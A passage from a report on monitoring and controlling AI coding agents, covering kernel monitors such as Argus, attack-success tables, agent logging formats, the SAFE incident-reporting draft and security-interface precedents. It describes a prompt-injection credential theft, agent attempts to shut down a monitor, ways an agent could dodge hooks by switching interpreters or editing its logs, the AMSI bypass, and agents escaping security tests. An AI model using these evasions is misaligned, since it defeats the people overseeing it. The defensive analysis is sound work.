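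The slowdown was at most 8%. But Bao and colleagues didn't measure how often the identifier reaches unrelated processes or fails to reach related ones. Unrelated links are a concern because a file that many programs open could spread one identifier across much of the machine. Agent-Warden has a similar problem because it deliberately links a parent process to whatever its finished child had touched, even if no data passed between them.

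#### Using the joined record to block actions

Argus also uses the joined record to stop actions. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to fix a failing test.

1. Argus copies the request from the agent's traffic to the model. It accepts the text as the user's only if it matches something the user typed or supplied through another channel that Argus watches, so text from a web page can't pass as a request.
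2. From the request and the company's settings, it works out that the agent may change files in the project and contact an approved package registry.
3. The agent edits the code and installs a package, and both actions go ahead at once.
4. A malicious instruction in a file makes one program read a cloud credential and pass it to another for upload. Argus tracks the credential from the first program to the second and holds the connection before any data leaves.
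5. No rule permits the destination, so a small language model compares the action with the user's request and rejects it. Argus kills the uploading program, and the agent carries on with its task.

Argus therefore gets a reliable copy of the user's request without trusting the host to label it. It would probably still let the invented package install if the package registry was on the approved list. It would step in only if the package's code tried something like sending a password to an outside server.

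Kashyap and colleagues tested Argus on 126 attacks and 43 harmless tasks:

| Model running the agent | Attacks that succeeded without Argus | With Argus | Harmless tasks that raised an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0% | 0% |

In the paper's headline result, an average of 74% of attacks failed, but this includes attacks that the models refused on their own. Argus reduced the success rate by about 29 percentage points on average, and the results for each type of attack suggest that this slightly overstates its effect. GPT-5.1's success rate with Argus includes attempts to shut down the monitor, which its rate without Argus leaves out. When those attempts are excluded, the success rate with Argus is about 44%.

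Argus did best against attacks that ran unexpected commands or stole credentials. It did much worse against attacks made up of file reads, searches or web requests that resembled ordinary work. On three of the four models, between 20% and 47% of those attacks failed. Giving a monitor the user's request therefore helps, but the monitor still has to judge whether an ordinary-looking action serves that request. The researchers measured how long Argus takes to start, about 21 milliseconds, but not how long an agent waits while the language model judges a held action.

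#### A shared identifier

AgentSight, AgentLoupe and Argus all reconstruct the link between a tool call and the process started to carry it out. The host already has this information because it handles the call and starts the process. If the host reported both, a kernel monitor could label that process and its descendants without guessing.

Part of this already exists. W3C Trace Context is a web standard for passing an identifier between programs so that their records can be joined. Anthropic's toolkit for building agents passes this identifier to the Claude Code process, and GitHub's *Built-in telemetry support* describes a similar option for Copilot. guardscope puts identifiers in MCP messages or HTTP headers, and the controls copy them into their logs.

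But these identifiers don't appear in system calls. For actions that crossed no control, guardscope had to recognise the kernel event by its target, such as a particular file. That works in a scripted test, where the researchers choose the targets in advance, but not with a real agent. Monitors can't rely on records from the programs an agent starts to supply the missing information either. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring usage*, Claude Code doesn't pass its OpenTelemetry settings to the programs it runs, so their records don't automatically go to the same place as Claude Code's own.

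A small addition to a host contract could close the gap by requiring hosts to report the process number and start time for each tool call that launches a program. The start time matters because operating systems reuse process numbers. The AARTS event for the package install lacks these fields, as do the Claude Code, Cursor and Codex records compared earlier. A pre-tool hook couldn't supply them because it runs before the process exists. The host would have to send them just after launch, which is soon enough for an investigation but perhaps too late to block the program's first action.

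A compromised host could send a false identifier or none. But its system calls would still appear in the kernel record, and a process with no matching tool call would be a reason to raise an alarm. guardscope already makes a similar check. It reports a finding when the kernel record contains an action that a control should have inspected but the control's log has no matching entry.

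## The case for standardising records and leaving control to each host

guardscope's check works because it has two records to compare. The most modest proposal for agent hosts is to standardise such records and nothing else. Hosts would agree on how to write down what an agent did, so that a security team could search the activity of all its agents in the same way. Each product would still decide for itself what to block.

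Supporters argue that records are easier to agree on than controls, can't halt anyone's work, and are something investigators need anyway. According to VentureBeat, the main question about an agent is often what it did, not just what text it produced. The Agent Control Standard's tracing profile and AARM's signed receipts are also records, so the disagreement is about whether a standard should also cover controls.

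### Elastic's audit of Cursor

Elastic, which sells software for storing and searching logs, gave hundreds of its developers a coding agent and then realised it had no record of what the agent did. Its endpoint security software couldn't tell an agent's commands from a developer's, because both run under the developer's account. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes the fix, a 280-line script attached to Cursor's hooks. When the agent is about to run a shell command:

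1. Cursor starts the script, sends it the event and waits.
2. The script replies "allow" straight away, whatever the command is.
3. It then adds a line to a log file on the developer's machine, with the time, user, machine, session, model and command.
4. Elastic's log collector, already installed on the machine, sends the line to a central database.

Elastic could have used the same hook to block commands. It decided against that for a first rollout because it expected developers to remove anything that slowed them down.

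The script still uses blocking hooks, because they carry the most detail and because Cursor's only event for file reads is a blocking one. Cursor pauses at each of these hooks, so a script that hung before replying could stall the agent. A recorder can therefore halt work, depending on how it is attached. For this reason, Elastic's script replies before it tries to write to the disk, but if the logging step then fails, the command runs and leaves no record.

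In the first two months, the script logged more than 13 million events from over 1,100 machines. File reads outnumbered shell commands by about four to one. Elastic also found more than 300 MCP servers in use, 86% of them by only one or two people. Its earlier list had included only the servers people had remembered to mention.

Once somebody reports the invented package, `quick-auth-utils`, as malicious, the company can search this log's command field to find every monitored machine where Cursor tried to install it. A second search, of the events Cursor sends after a command runs, shows which of those commands completed. Both searches work even if no monitor recognised the package as dangerous at the time of the attack.

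But an empty log may also mean the recorder is broken. Elastic's rollout tools reported success on every machine while no events arrived, because Cursor reads its hook settings only at startup and nobody had restarted it. Cursor also silently skipped the script when its path contained a space. A developer with administrator rights can remove the hooks or edit the log before the collector sends it. Elastic recommends comparing the log with a separate inventory of machines where Cursor is installed, so that machines sending no events can be identified.

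The script leaves out file contents, prompts and model responses. Elastic says this made the rollout much easier to explain to its engineers, because nobody would be reading their conversations. It also means an analyst who finds the install can't tell whether the user asked for it.

Elastic's experience also shows why a shared format would help. The first version of the script stored each event much as Cursor sent it. The command appeared in different places for different events, which made searches slow to write. Elastic then rewrote the script to put the common fields in fixed places. Without a standard, every company has to do this work again for every host.

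### What happened to earlier log formats

Security teams have had the same problem with firewalls, servers and virus scanners for decades, and at least five groups have tried to solve it with a common format.

In 2007 the IETF, which publishes the internet's technical standards, released the Intrusion Detection Message Exchange Format (IDMEF) as an experimental specification. IDMEF defined a detailed XML structure for alerts from intrusion detection systems, with fields for an attack's source, target and type. Some open-source tools, such as Prelude, adopted it, but few commercial vendors did. Producing alerts in this format was laborious, and a vendor that sold its own alert console gained little by making its alerts readable in a rival's.

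ArcSight, which sold software for collecting security logs, took a simpler approach with its Common Event Format. Each event is one line of text, with a short header (vendor, product, severity and so on) followed by named values. Makers of firewalls and other security products adopted it widely, probably because it was easy to add and their customers already owned ArcSight. The format has custom fields whose meaning each vendor chooses, so two products can both follow it and still put the same fact in different fields.

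MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, tried to write a more complete format that no vendor owned. Its Common Event Expression consisted of a dictionary of fields, a taxonomy of events, several encodings and a set of profiles (MITRE, 2011). Critics objected that it described more than one encoding without requiring any, so two compliant products might be unable to read each other's logs. But according to MITRE's *Common Event Expression*, the project ended because the government organisation that paid for it changed its priorities and withdrew the money. MITRE offered the specifications to anyone who would continue them, but the project's site, last updated in November 2014, is still an archive.

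#### Elastic Common Schema

Elastic Common Schema standardises field names, so a search for a user or a file path works on logs from any source. Elastic's own products use it, and the Cursor script follows its conventions for part of each record. In April 2023 Elastic donated the schema to OpenTelemetry, which announced that the two schemas would converge into one that would succeed Elastic's.

That merger hasn't happened. Elastic's *ECS & OpenTelemetry* now describes the donation as a decision about direction and says that convergence is impossible in some areas. For example, both schemas have stable fields that mean the same thing but have different names, and renaming either would break the searches and dashboards built on it. Elastic still issues its schema separately, and its *OTel Alignment Overview* summarises how far each group of fields in version 9.5.0 aligns with version 1.38.0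 of OpenTelemetry's conventions. The two organisations wanted to merge their schemas and had no commercial reason to obstruct each other, so the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to unify formats already in use.

#### OCSF

The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) has had the broadest support. It defines classes of event, such as a process launch or an API call, and the fields each class contains. Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Splunk led its launch in August 2022, and *Tech companies launch cyber framework to establish common taxonomy for information sharing* (Friedman, 2022) lists 15 other companies, including CrowdStrike, Okta and Palo Alto Networks. Splunk's *OCSF Celebrates First Anniversary* (2023) reported 145 participating organisations when the schema became generally available. By March 2026 there were 200, with more than 1,280 contributors, according to AWS's *OCSF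 Achieves ITU Support*.

AWS and Splunk sell products that collect other companies' logs, so security vendors have a reason to write logs those products can read. ArcSight's format had the same advantage, but IDMEF and Common Event Expression did not. Five cases are too few to prove that this advantage determined which formats vendors adopted, but it fits the cases better than technical quality does.

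The number of contributors doesn't show how many products write OCSF records, and some large vendors translate them instead. Google Cloud's *Change log for OCSF* documents a parser that converts OCSF into Google's own schema. Microsoft has a separate schema for agent events in Sentinel, its log-analysis product. *Security Event Framework for AI Systems* (Iqbal, December 2025) proposed another set of event types for agents. Iqbal's employer, Zscaler, helped launch OCSF.

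Formal approval has also been slow. According to AWS, member states of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, supported ratifying OCSF as an international standard by June 2026 when they considered it in December 2025. But ITU's *Executive Summary* (2026) of the June meeting doesn't list it among the texts that members approved or advanced towards approval. In August, the Russian Federation's *Critical issues in the new draft Recommendation ITU-T X.icd-schemas* (2026) challenged the draft. A day later, the United Kingdom, Amazon and Cisco's *X.icd-schemas* (2026) proposed a tenth revision of the draft, partly to repair its catalogue of event classes.

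This history only partly supports the claim that records are easy to agree on. Companies readily join a shared format but rarely give up the one they have. A stronger argument for starting with records is that disagreement over them does less damage than disagreement over control. A company that has been translating a field wrongly can correct the translation and search the stored logs again, but if an adapter mistranslates a "deny", the command has already run by the time anyone finds the error.

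### What the formats specify for agents

OpenTelemetry and OCSF have both added fields for AI. OpenTelemetry began as a way for engineers to find slow or failing software. It records work as spans, each describing one operation with a start and an end. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span called `execute_tool` for a tool call. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds spans for creating an agent, running one, and running a workflow of several agents.

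OCSF added its `ai_operation` profile, a group of fields that can be attached to existing event classes, in version 1.8.0 in March 2026. lmodel's *Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF)*, a third-party rendering of the schema, shows the profile attached to three classes in the development version of 1.9.0: API activity, data-store activity and process activity.

| | OpenTelemetry | OCSF |
|---|---|---|
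| How it records a tool call | An `execute_tool` span | An event in an existing class, with the AI profile attached |
| Main fields for agents | Tool name and call identifier; agent, conversation and model on the span for the whole run | Model, token counts and the role behind each message, plus the fields of the class |
| Status | Development | Part of a released version |
| Prompts | Not recorded unless someone opts in | Up to the product |
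| Tool arguments | Not recorded unless someone opts in | Up to the product |

"Development" means that names can still change, and they have. Greptime (2026), a database company, traces changes to the AI conventions in every release from version 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system`, the field for the model's provider, with `gen_ai.provider.name`. To avoid breaking existing dashboards, OpenTelemetry tells software built on version 1.36 or earlier to keep sending the old names by default. Two hosts can therefore both follow the conventions but use different names for the provider field, so a search that uses only one name misses the other host's activity.

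In June 2026 the OpenTelemetry project moved its AI conventions to their own repository so they could develop faster. By 21 August they had no official release there (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*). A host maker that adopts them now will probably have to revise its exports later, but that is still less work than inventing its own field names.

The defaults matter more for security than the names do. By default, OpenTelemetry leaves prompts, instructions and model outputs out of the record because they are large and often sensitive. Storing them costs money, privacy law may restrict it, and the engineers who read performance data may have no good reason to read users' conversations. For production systems, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere and putting a reference to it in the span. A company could then let most staff see the spans but only investigators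 open the content. This is a good compromise, but the conventions don't yet define a common way to write the reference, so a monitor from another vendor may not be able to follow it.

### The package install as a record

Suppose the agent installs the invented package on a host that follows OpenTelemetry's conventions and keeps the default settings. In simplified form, the span looks like this:

```json
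{
  "name": "execute_tool Bash",
  "start_time": "2026-03-05T10:12:07Z",
  "end_time": "2026-03-05T10:12:11Z",
  "attributes": {
    "gen_ai.operation.name": "execute_tool",
    "gen_ai.tool.name": "Bash",
    "gen_ai.tool.call.id": "call_71"
  }
}
```

The record shows that the agent used the shell for four seconds. It doesn't mention `npm` or the package, so a later search for `quick-auth-utils` would find nothing. If the company has opted in to recording arguments, the span has one more attribute:

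```json
"gen_ai.tool.call.arguments": {
  "command": "npm install quick-auth-utils"
}
```

That is enough for an investigation but not for prevention.

| What a monitor needs to stop the install | What the span offers |
|---|---|
| Notice before the command runs | Normally sent only after the command has finished |
| The package name | Present only if the company records arguments |
| Whether the user named the package | No field; the monitor can search the conversation if the company records it |
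| The age of the package | No field; the monitor can ask the package registry |
| A way to refuse | None |

Timing is the hardest of these to fix. A package can run its own code during installation, so it may already have copied a password in those four seconds. A monitor that reads the span can only respond afterwards, for example by having the password changed.

The conventions also have no field for a verdict. If a hook blocks the install, the tool never runs, and the host may not produce an `execute_tool` span. An investigator would then have to look for the denial in the monitor's log or in whatever the host exports under its own field names.

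Using a format designed for performance data carries a further risk. Engineers often keep only a sample of their spans to save money, and OpenTelemetry's conventions list the fields that can guide which ones they keep. Losing the record of one tool call has little effect on a measurement of average speed, but that record may be the only trace of an attack. A company that relies on these records for security has to keep the record of every tool call.

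OCSF also makes it unclear which event class the install belongs in. OWASP's older Agent Observability Standard treats a tool call as an API event, and its example names the agent, the tool server and the operation. A product that watches processes would more naturally record the start of `npm` as process activity. OCSF's application lifecycle class covers installing software, but the AI profile doesn't attach to it, so a record there would lack the fields that identify the work as an agent's. Three products could follow OCSF correctly and put the same install in three classes, and an analyst would have to search all of them unless the vendors agreed on one.

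### SAFE and the exchange of incident reports

Standardised records are more useful when organisations share them. On 4 August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations, published a draft for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat among the drafters. Members would send SAFE confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses, and SAFE would look for controls that fail repeatedly and recommend improvements.

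Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* describes the draft, which would require members to report when an AI system enters another organisation's systems without permission, exposes confidential information, or continues to probe a live target after its operator suspects the activity is unauthorised. Members would have to report even if the agent mistakenly believed it was in a simulation. The proposal followed several incidents in which agents broke out of security tests and reached real systems.

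The member would notify affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a first confidential report within four business days. Where appropriate, it would publish a preliminary account within 30 days, and an update on repairs would follow within 90. It would also preserve the evidence, including prompts, records of the agent's steps, tool calls, identities, permissions and credentials.

A company that used OpenTelemetry's defaults would have no prompts or tool call arguments to preserve. Elastic's log would contain the commands but not the prompts. SAFE's members would therefore have to collect more than either one does, before they knew which sessions would matter. They would also have to protect the stored conversations and credentials, which would attract attackers. Keeping full content for a short period and preserving it only after an incident would limit that risk, but the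 content would be lost for any attack that nobody noticed in time.

Justin Boitano of NVIDIA told Axios that the host, which he calls the harness, is the agent's flight recorder. The comparison is useful, but it overstates how well the host's records are protected. A flight recorder is built to survive a crash, and the crew can't rewrite it. Elastic's log, however, sits for a time in a file that the developer can edit, and an agent running under the developer's account could probably edit it too.

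The drafters also cite NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary reports from pilots and others. The US aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report unintentional violations to it. SAFE has no such protection, according to Axios, so a company that reports an incident could give evidence to people who sue it. At the launch, before any member had a damaging incident to report under the scheme, Julien Soriano of NVIDIA said there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share.

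## What earlier security interfaces achieved

Operating systems and cloud platforms have let outside security software block actions for more than twenty years. Their histories show what it took for outsiders to get that power and how much they could do with it. Linux developers standardised control but left out logging, the opposite of what supporters of common records chose.

### Linux Security Modules

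In 2001 the US National Security Agency showed Linux kernel developers SELinux, its system of stricter access controls. Several rival systems already existed, each distributed as its own set of changes to the kernel. *Linux Security Modules* (Wright, Cowan and colleagues, 2002) describes how Linus Torvalds, who leads the development of Linux, avoided choosing between them by asking for an interface that all of them could use. He wanted the interface to be simple and efficient, to change the kernel as little as possible, and to let people switch security models just by loading a different module.

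The resulting framework places hooks in the kernel just before it touches an object such as a file or a process. When a program asks for a new directory, for example:

1. The kernel finds the parent directory and runs its ordinary permission checks. If they fail, the request ends there and the module is never consulted.
2. The kernel calls the security module and passes its own internal records of the parent directory and the proposed new one.
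3. The module returns either success or an error. An error cancels the request.
4. If the directory is created, the kernel calls the module again so that it can label the new object. This call can't refuse anything.

Earlier security modules intercepted the system call itself, when the kernel had only the name the program supplied. A program could change what that name referred to between the check and the action. Linux Security Modules prevents this because the module checks the object the kernel is about to use. A monitor that approves an agent's `npm test` has the same weakness as the earlier modules, since another process could edit the test script before it runs.

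The kernel also stores labels for the module without interpreting them. A module can mark a process as confidential and read that mark at the next check. Under Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, the host has to keep such labels between checks.

Wright and colleagues deliberately kept the scope small. Most hooks can only refuse what the kernel was about to allow, because letting modules overrule refusals would have required many more hooks. They left out dedicated auditing support partly because kernel developers were more willing to accept the need for access control. They also left Linux's existing permission checks in place, since moving them would almost certainly have introduced security bugs.

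The small scope kept the overhead low. Compiling the kernel took at most 0.3% longer with the framework. A web server handled 5% to 7% fewer connections per second, mostly because of the network hooks. SELinux's own checks added more overhead, bringing the drop to about 16% on one processor and 21% on two.

The framework entered the standard kernel with version 2.6 in 2003. *MP 4*, a University of Illinois programming assignment, lists AppArmor among the modules the kernel's developers later accepted. It also lists a module for eBPF, the technology behind most of the kernel monitors described earlier. Rival projects had a good reason to adopt the framework because it freed them from maintaining their own modified kernels.

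Linux never found a general way to combine security modules. Wright and colleagues note that combining arbitrary security policies is known to be intractable, so their design let the first module loaded decide whether to consult any others. *AARTS* has the same problem when several hooks are registered for one event. Unless someone configures a stricter rule, the host blocks an action only if every hook returns "deny". This is a poor default because some hooks never deny anything. Elastic's logging script for Cursor, for example, always replies "allow". If a company ran a similar script beside a security engine on an AARTS host with the default settings, its "allow" would override every denial from the engine.

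### The Antimalware Scan Interface

Microsoft's Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI), introduced with Windows 10 in 2015, is the closest precedent for a contract between agent hosts and monitors. It deals with scripts that attackers disguise, often by encoding them, so that file scanners miss them. The script interpreter must recover the real instructions before running them. Microsoft's *How the Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI) helps you defend against malware* tells developers to request a scan at that point, when the script is ready for the scripting engine.

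The application passes the scanner the content, a name for it such as a file name, and optionally a session identifier that links several pieces of one script. The scanner returns a number, and if it is above a fixed threshold, the application should refuse to run the content. The scanner can't rewrite the script or ask the user what to do. As in AARTS, the application supplies the content and enforces the verdict, and the security vendor handles detection.

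text/plain's *Defensive Technology* (2024), a blog post about the interface, calls it "pluggable on both sides", because any application can request a scan and any security product can answer. On the application side, though, most of the callers it lists belong to Microsoft: PowerShell, the Windows script hosts, the .NET platform, Office macros and several server products. Microsoft could add the calls itself and give antivirus vendors a useful stream of events from the start.

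AMSI's coverage is weaker for interpreters that Microsoft doesn't own. Microsoft states that AMSI doesn't currently support Python or Perl. If a scanner blocks a coding agent's PowerShell command, the agent could write a Python script that AMSI wouldn't cover, much as an agent can avoid a host's hook by choosing another tool.

AMSI also doesn't give the scanner the context of a command. If an agent on Windows installs the invented package through PowerShell, the scanner already receives the text `npm install quick-auth-utils`, but no information about whether the user named the package.

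An agent host could in principle also use AMSI today to report tool calls, along with the user's request. Microsoft's developer reference includes a function, `AmsiNotifyOperation`, that notifies the scanner of an arbitrary operation. But AMSI has no standard fields for a user request or a tool name, so every scanner would have to support every host's format. A contract such as AARTS would still be needed to define those fields, even on a platform where applications can already send data to scanners.

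If AMSI fails, what happens next depends on the calling application. PowerShell carries on without scanning if the interface fails to start. In 2016, security researcher Matt Graeber showed that a single line of PowerShell could set the internal flag that records such a failure, so that the session then ran scripts unscanned. The weakness arose because the control ran inside the process it was supposed to check, as many agent hooks do.

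Microsoft has tightened its checks on scanners. Depending on the machine's settings, Windows may refuse to load a scanner's component that lacks a valid signature, according to Microsoft's *Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI)*. This protects applications from fake scanners but does not stop an application from skipping the scan.

### Apple's Endpoint Security framework

Apple introduced Endpoint Security in 2019 as it began to push security vendors' code out of the macOS kernel. A vendor needs Apple's permission to use it. The vendor's program runs as an ordinary process and subscribes to events such as starting a program or mounting a disk. pkg.go.dev's *endpointsecurity*, documentation for a third-party library that uses the framework, says the program can authorise pending events or receive notifications of events that have already happened.

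The interface builds in Ferrando's distinction between decision events and observation events, so a developer can tell from an event's type whether the system will wait for a reply. In Claude Code, whether the system waits can depend on the `async` setting instead.

Apple's *es_auth_result_t* defines two replies to an authorisation event, allow and deny. When a program asks to open a file, the monitor instead returns the kinds of access it will permit. It can let the program read the file but not write to it, which is a limited form of the "modify" reply in the Agent Control Standard.

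Every authorisation event has a deadline. According to Apple's *deadline*, if the monitor misses it, the system may terminate the monitor's process, or restart it if it was installed as a system extension. Apple thus penalises the security vendor for slowness, whereas an agent host usually carries on without the verdict. A terminated monitor can't block anything either, so the rule keeps the computer responsive at some risk to its security.

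Even a documented deadline can confuse developers. In *Endpoint Security Framework deadline*, a thread on Apple's forum, a developer found a 15-second deadline on file-open events, yet the system killed the process after five or six seconds. An Apple engineer explained that the deadline reflects how long the system will stall the operation, and that the monitor doesn't have all the information behind it. Apple has since added a macOS 27 function, documented in *es_set_deadline_max_milliseconds(_:_:_:_:)*, that lets a monitor set a maximum deadline for chosen events. The system can also reply on behalf of a late monitor. According to an Apple engineer in *New EndpointSecurity helper functions*, the monitor can detect this because its own reply then produces a duplicate-response error.

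Apple could impose all this because it controls macOS. It first discouraged kernel extensions and then stopped loading many of them by default, so vendors had to switch to keep supporting the Mac. Vendors also depend on Apple for the list of events. In macOS 26.4, Apple added seven undocumented events with names such as `RESERVED_0`. *Reverse Engineering macOS 26.4's Undocumented Socket Bind Events* describes how the security company Phorion, building on work by the researcher Patrick Wardle, examined the raw data to find out what some of them reported. Two concerned network connections, which a security product would want to see.

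### Kubernetes admission webhooks

Kubernetes is an open-source system for running software across many machines. Anyone who wants to start or change something in it sends a request to its API server, and an admission webhook lets an outside service check that request before it takes effect. For example, if a company permits only software images from its own registry, the webhook can reject a developer's request to run one from elsewhere. The API server sends the webhook a record of each request over HTTP, including who made it, the operation and the full description of what the developer wants to run.

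Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* divides webhooks into mutating ones, which can edit a request, and validating ones, which can only accept or reject it. The API server calls the mutating webhooks first, so the validating webhooks check the version that will take effect. The AARTS draft does not specify this order, and adopting the Kubernetes rule would fix that.

The administrator chooses what happens when a webhook doesn't answer. According to SUSE's *Policy evaluation timeout protection*, the API server waits for a set time and then treats the call as failed. SUSE's own product adds a separate limit on each policy, three seconds in one example. Kubernetes has two settings for failed calls, `Ignore` and `Fail`. The current version of the interface defaults to `Fail`, which rejects the request. This can cause outages, because if the webhook service runs inside the cluster and crashes,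 the API server may reject the request to restart it. Administrators therefore normally exempt the webhook's own components.

According to *The Wonders and Woes of Webhooks*, a conference talk, an early form of Kubernetes webhooks appeared in version 1.7, and both current types came with version 1.9. Cloud companies sell competing Kubernetes services, but they build on the same API server, so a webhook written for one will usually work on another. This shared code makes Kubernetes a partial exception to the rule that a single company has to own the platform.

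### The dispute over the Windows kernel

Windows took much longer to settle on an interface. For years antivirus products had altered the running kernel to intercept actions. In 2006, as Microsoft prepared Windows Vista, Symantec and McAfee objected to Kernel Patch Protection, which blocks such changes in 64-bit Windows. They argued that it would disable some of their defences but not stop determined attackers. Microsoft had also just begun selling its own antivirus product, so it would be deciding what its rivals could see. Microsoft replied that altering the kernel made Windows unstable, that malware used the same technique, and that the rule applied to its own products too. Some vendors agreed, and Sophos said its product could work with the protection switched on.

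In October 2006, while the European Commission was scrutinizing Vista, Microsoft promised to build documented interfaces for security vendors. The first shipped with Vista's first service pack in 2008. They let a vendor's kernel driver stop a program from starting, for example, without altering the kernel. In December 2009, when the Commission settled a competition case over web browsers, Microsoft also published an undertaking on interoperability, in which it promised to document the Windows interfaces its own security products used and make them available to competing products.

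Vendors could now watch and block actions through supported interfaces, but their code still ran in the kernel, where a fault can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty data file. The file made the company's kernel driver look for a 21st input when there were only 20, so the driver read memory it shouldn't have. The fault crashed 8.5 million PCs, according to *Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel* (Cimpanu, 2026). Microsoft already required vendors to sign and test their drivers, but the Windows specialist Pavel Yosifovich told Geller of Cybersecurity Dive that this was "not bulletproof". The tests couldn't catch a bad data file sent out afterwards.

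After the outage, a Microsoft spokesperson told *The Wall Street Journal* that the company couldn't close off Windows as Apple had closed off macOS, because of its 2009 understanding with the Commission. The Commission replied that Microsoft was free to choose its own security design. The Commission had the stronger argument, because the undertaking calls for equal access to interfaces, and Microsoft can provide that outside the kernel if its own products use the same interfaces.

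#### The replacement interface

Microsoft has since taken roughly that course. It met security vendors in September 2024. Watkiss's Sophos article, *Standing on the Windows platform, waiting for change*, described the meeting as an early discussion that set no policy. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced a private preview of the new interface for July 2025. The Windows endpoint security platform became generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026.

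Microsoft's *What's next* (2026) describes interfaces that let a security product running as an ordinary process observe and block activity involving files, processes, the registry (where Windows keeps its settings) and the Object Manager (which controls programs' access to system resources). *WESP* (DbgMan, 2026), a pseudonymous researcher's analysis of the software, explains how the blocking works. The security product compiles its rules outside the kernel and loads them into a driver written by Microsoft, which checks each event against them. The driver can stop a program from starting or make a file operation fail, and it also notifies the product.

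This differs from Apple's approach, in which the system sends each authorisation event to the vendor's process and waits for a response. The driver can apply a rule already loaded into it without waiting. An agent host could enforce a ban on `rm -rf` the same way. A preloaded rule would be less useful for deciding whether the user asked for a package, because that requires interpreting the conversation.

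Moving vendors' code out of the kernel doesn't remove every danger that the CrowdStrike outage exposed. The outage began with bad data, and vendors will still send data to a driver in the kernel, although Microsoft now writes the code that reads that data. Microsoft also says that Windows can recover if a security product or one of its rules causes trouble during start-up.

Vendors are only partly moving to the platform. Microsoft lists eight products, including its own Defender, with Bitdefender and Sophos due by the end of 2026 and the rest in the first half of 2027. CrowdStrike's Alex Ionescu describes the platform as a way to "augment" the company's kernel-level protection. One likely reason is limited coverage, since neither Microsoft's summary of the first release nor DbgMan's list of event types mentions network connections.

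The platform took 26 months from the first meeting to general release. Microsoft owned the operating system and had reason to hurry after an outage on 8.5 million PCs, but it still involved the vendors in the design. Cimpanu attributes this to Microsoft's wish to avoid accusations of favouring Defender. Microsoft told CRN that the process "has to be equal and transparent" to get full participation (*Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates*).

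Vendors took on duties in return. SecurityWeek reports that members of Microsoft's programme for antivirus companies must release updates gradually and monitor the effects. The AARTS draft sets no such requirement for security engines, although a bad engine update could stop every agent in a company if the company's hosts fail closed.

### The interfaces side by side

| Interface | Who adds the hooks | What the monitor receives | Possible replies | If the monitor fails | How adoption came about |
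|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux Security Modules | Kernel developers | Internal kernel objects, with the module's own labels | Mostly allow or deny | No separate rule; the module is part of the kernel and can crash it | One shared kernel; rival projects moved their systems to it |
| AMSI | Each application | Content, a name and an optional session | A risk score | The application decides | Microsoft changed its own interpreters and Office |
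| Apple Endpoint Security | Apple | A typed system event | Allow or deny; permitted access for file opens | The system may terminate or restart the monitor | Apple restricted kernel extensions |
| Kubernetes webhooks | Kubernetes developers | The full request and who made it | Allow or deny; mutating webhooks can edit | The administrator chooses | Part of the shared API server |
| Windows endpoint security platform | Microsoft | System events selected by rules | Block or allow; restrict access to some objects | Recovery if a fault affects start-up | Joint design with vendors after the 2024 outage |
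| AARTS | Each agent host | Tool call, with prompt and other context at higher levels | Allow, deny, ask | Proceeds by default; hosts must offer fail-closed | No major host so far |
| Agent Control Standard | Each agent host | User message, tool call and result; more in optional profiles | Allow, deny, modify, ask, defer | With current adapters, depends on the host's own hook | Adapters for a few hosts |

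### How far the analogy holds

The adoption column is the least encouraging for a host contract. Apple could make vendors switch to its interface, and Microsoft could edit PowerShell. Linux and Kubernetes each had a single codebase that everyone else built on. Agent hosts have no common owner or common code. The *agentseam* comparison covers 27 of them, and each maker would have to add the hooks separately. AMSI is the only older interface in the table that depended on independent applications to add hooks, and Python and Perl still don't support it after eleven years.

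Fogel prefers a comparison with OpenTelemetry, which many competing companies adopted without a common owner. But OpenTelemetry carries only records, so its success is weak evidence that host makers will let another company's software interrupt their products.

Earlier interfaces also had events with settled definitions. Creating a directory, for example, is the same event for every Linux security module. The launch release for the Agent Control Standard says a hook fires when an agent moves from planning to execution, but many hosts have no such boundary because the model may plan a little, run a command and plan again. Two hosts could report the transition at different moments, or one might never report it.

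Older security software also had to work out what events meant. A program that opens and rewrites thousands of files could be a backup tool or ransomware. The interface establishes what happened, and the security product infers what it means from the program's other actions. An agent contract can do the same for its simplest events, since "the host is about to run this exact command" is about as definite as "this program is about to start".

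An endpoint product can build its own history of earlier actions because the operating system reports them through the same interface. Much of an agent's history, however, is a conversation inside the host, so the host has to disclose it to the monitor. Neither Linux Security Modules nor Endpoint Security required a platform to disclose anything comparable.

The precedents therefore support the narrow core of a host contract much better than its more ambitious parts. A tool-call event that always waits for a reply, a small set of possible replies, a stated deadline and a fixed order for edits and checks have all worked elsewhere. Sending a monitor the assembled prompt or asking it to approve a shortened conversation has no similar track record. Wright and colleagues put off their more ambitious design until the basic hooks were accepted. AARTS's Basic level allows a similar start, though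 without the user's message.

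## Whether one policy means the same thing at every enforcement point

Supporters of a shared contract promise that a company can write a rule once and get the same protection on every host. Křoustek says that "detection logic written once works everywhere", and *AARTS* lists "identical protection across all compliant hosts" among its design goals. Adapters and portable policies already let a company keep one rule in one place, but they can't guarantee that the rule has the same effect on every host. The first real point of dispute between the proposals is whether a shared contract can guarantee this.

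Suppose a company lets an agent search a database of financial filings but limits each search to 100 results. The agent asks for 500. For the rule to mean the same thing everywhere, three conditions have to hold at every enforcement point:

- **The same question reaches the decision point.** The code that reports the call must not lose the number 500 or change the name of the tool.
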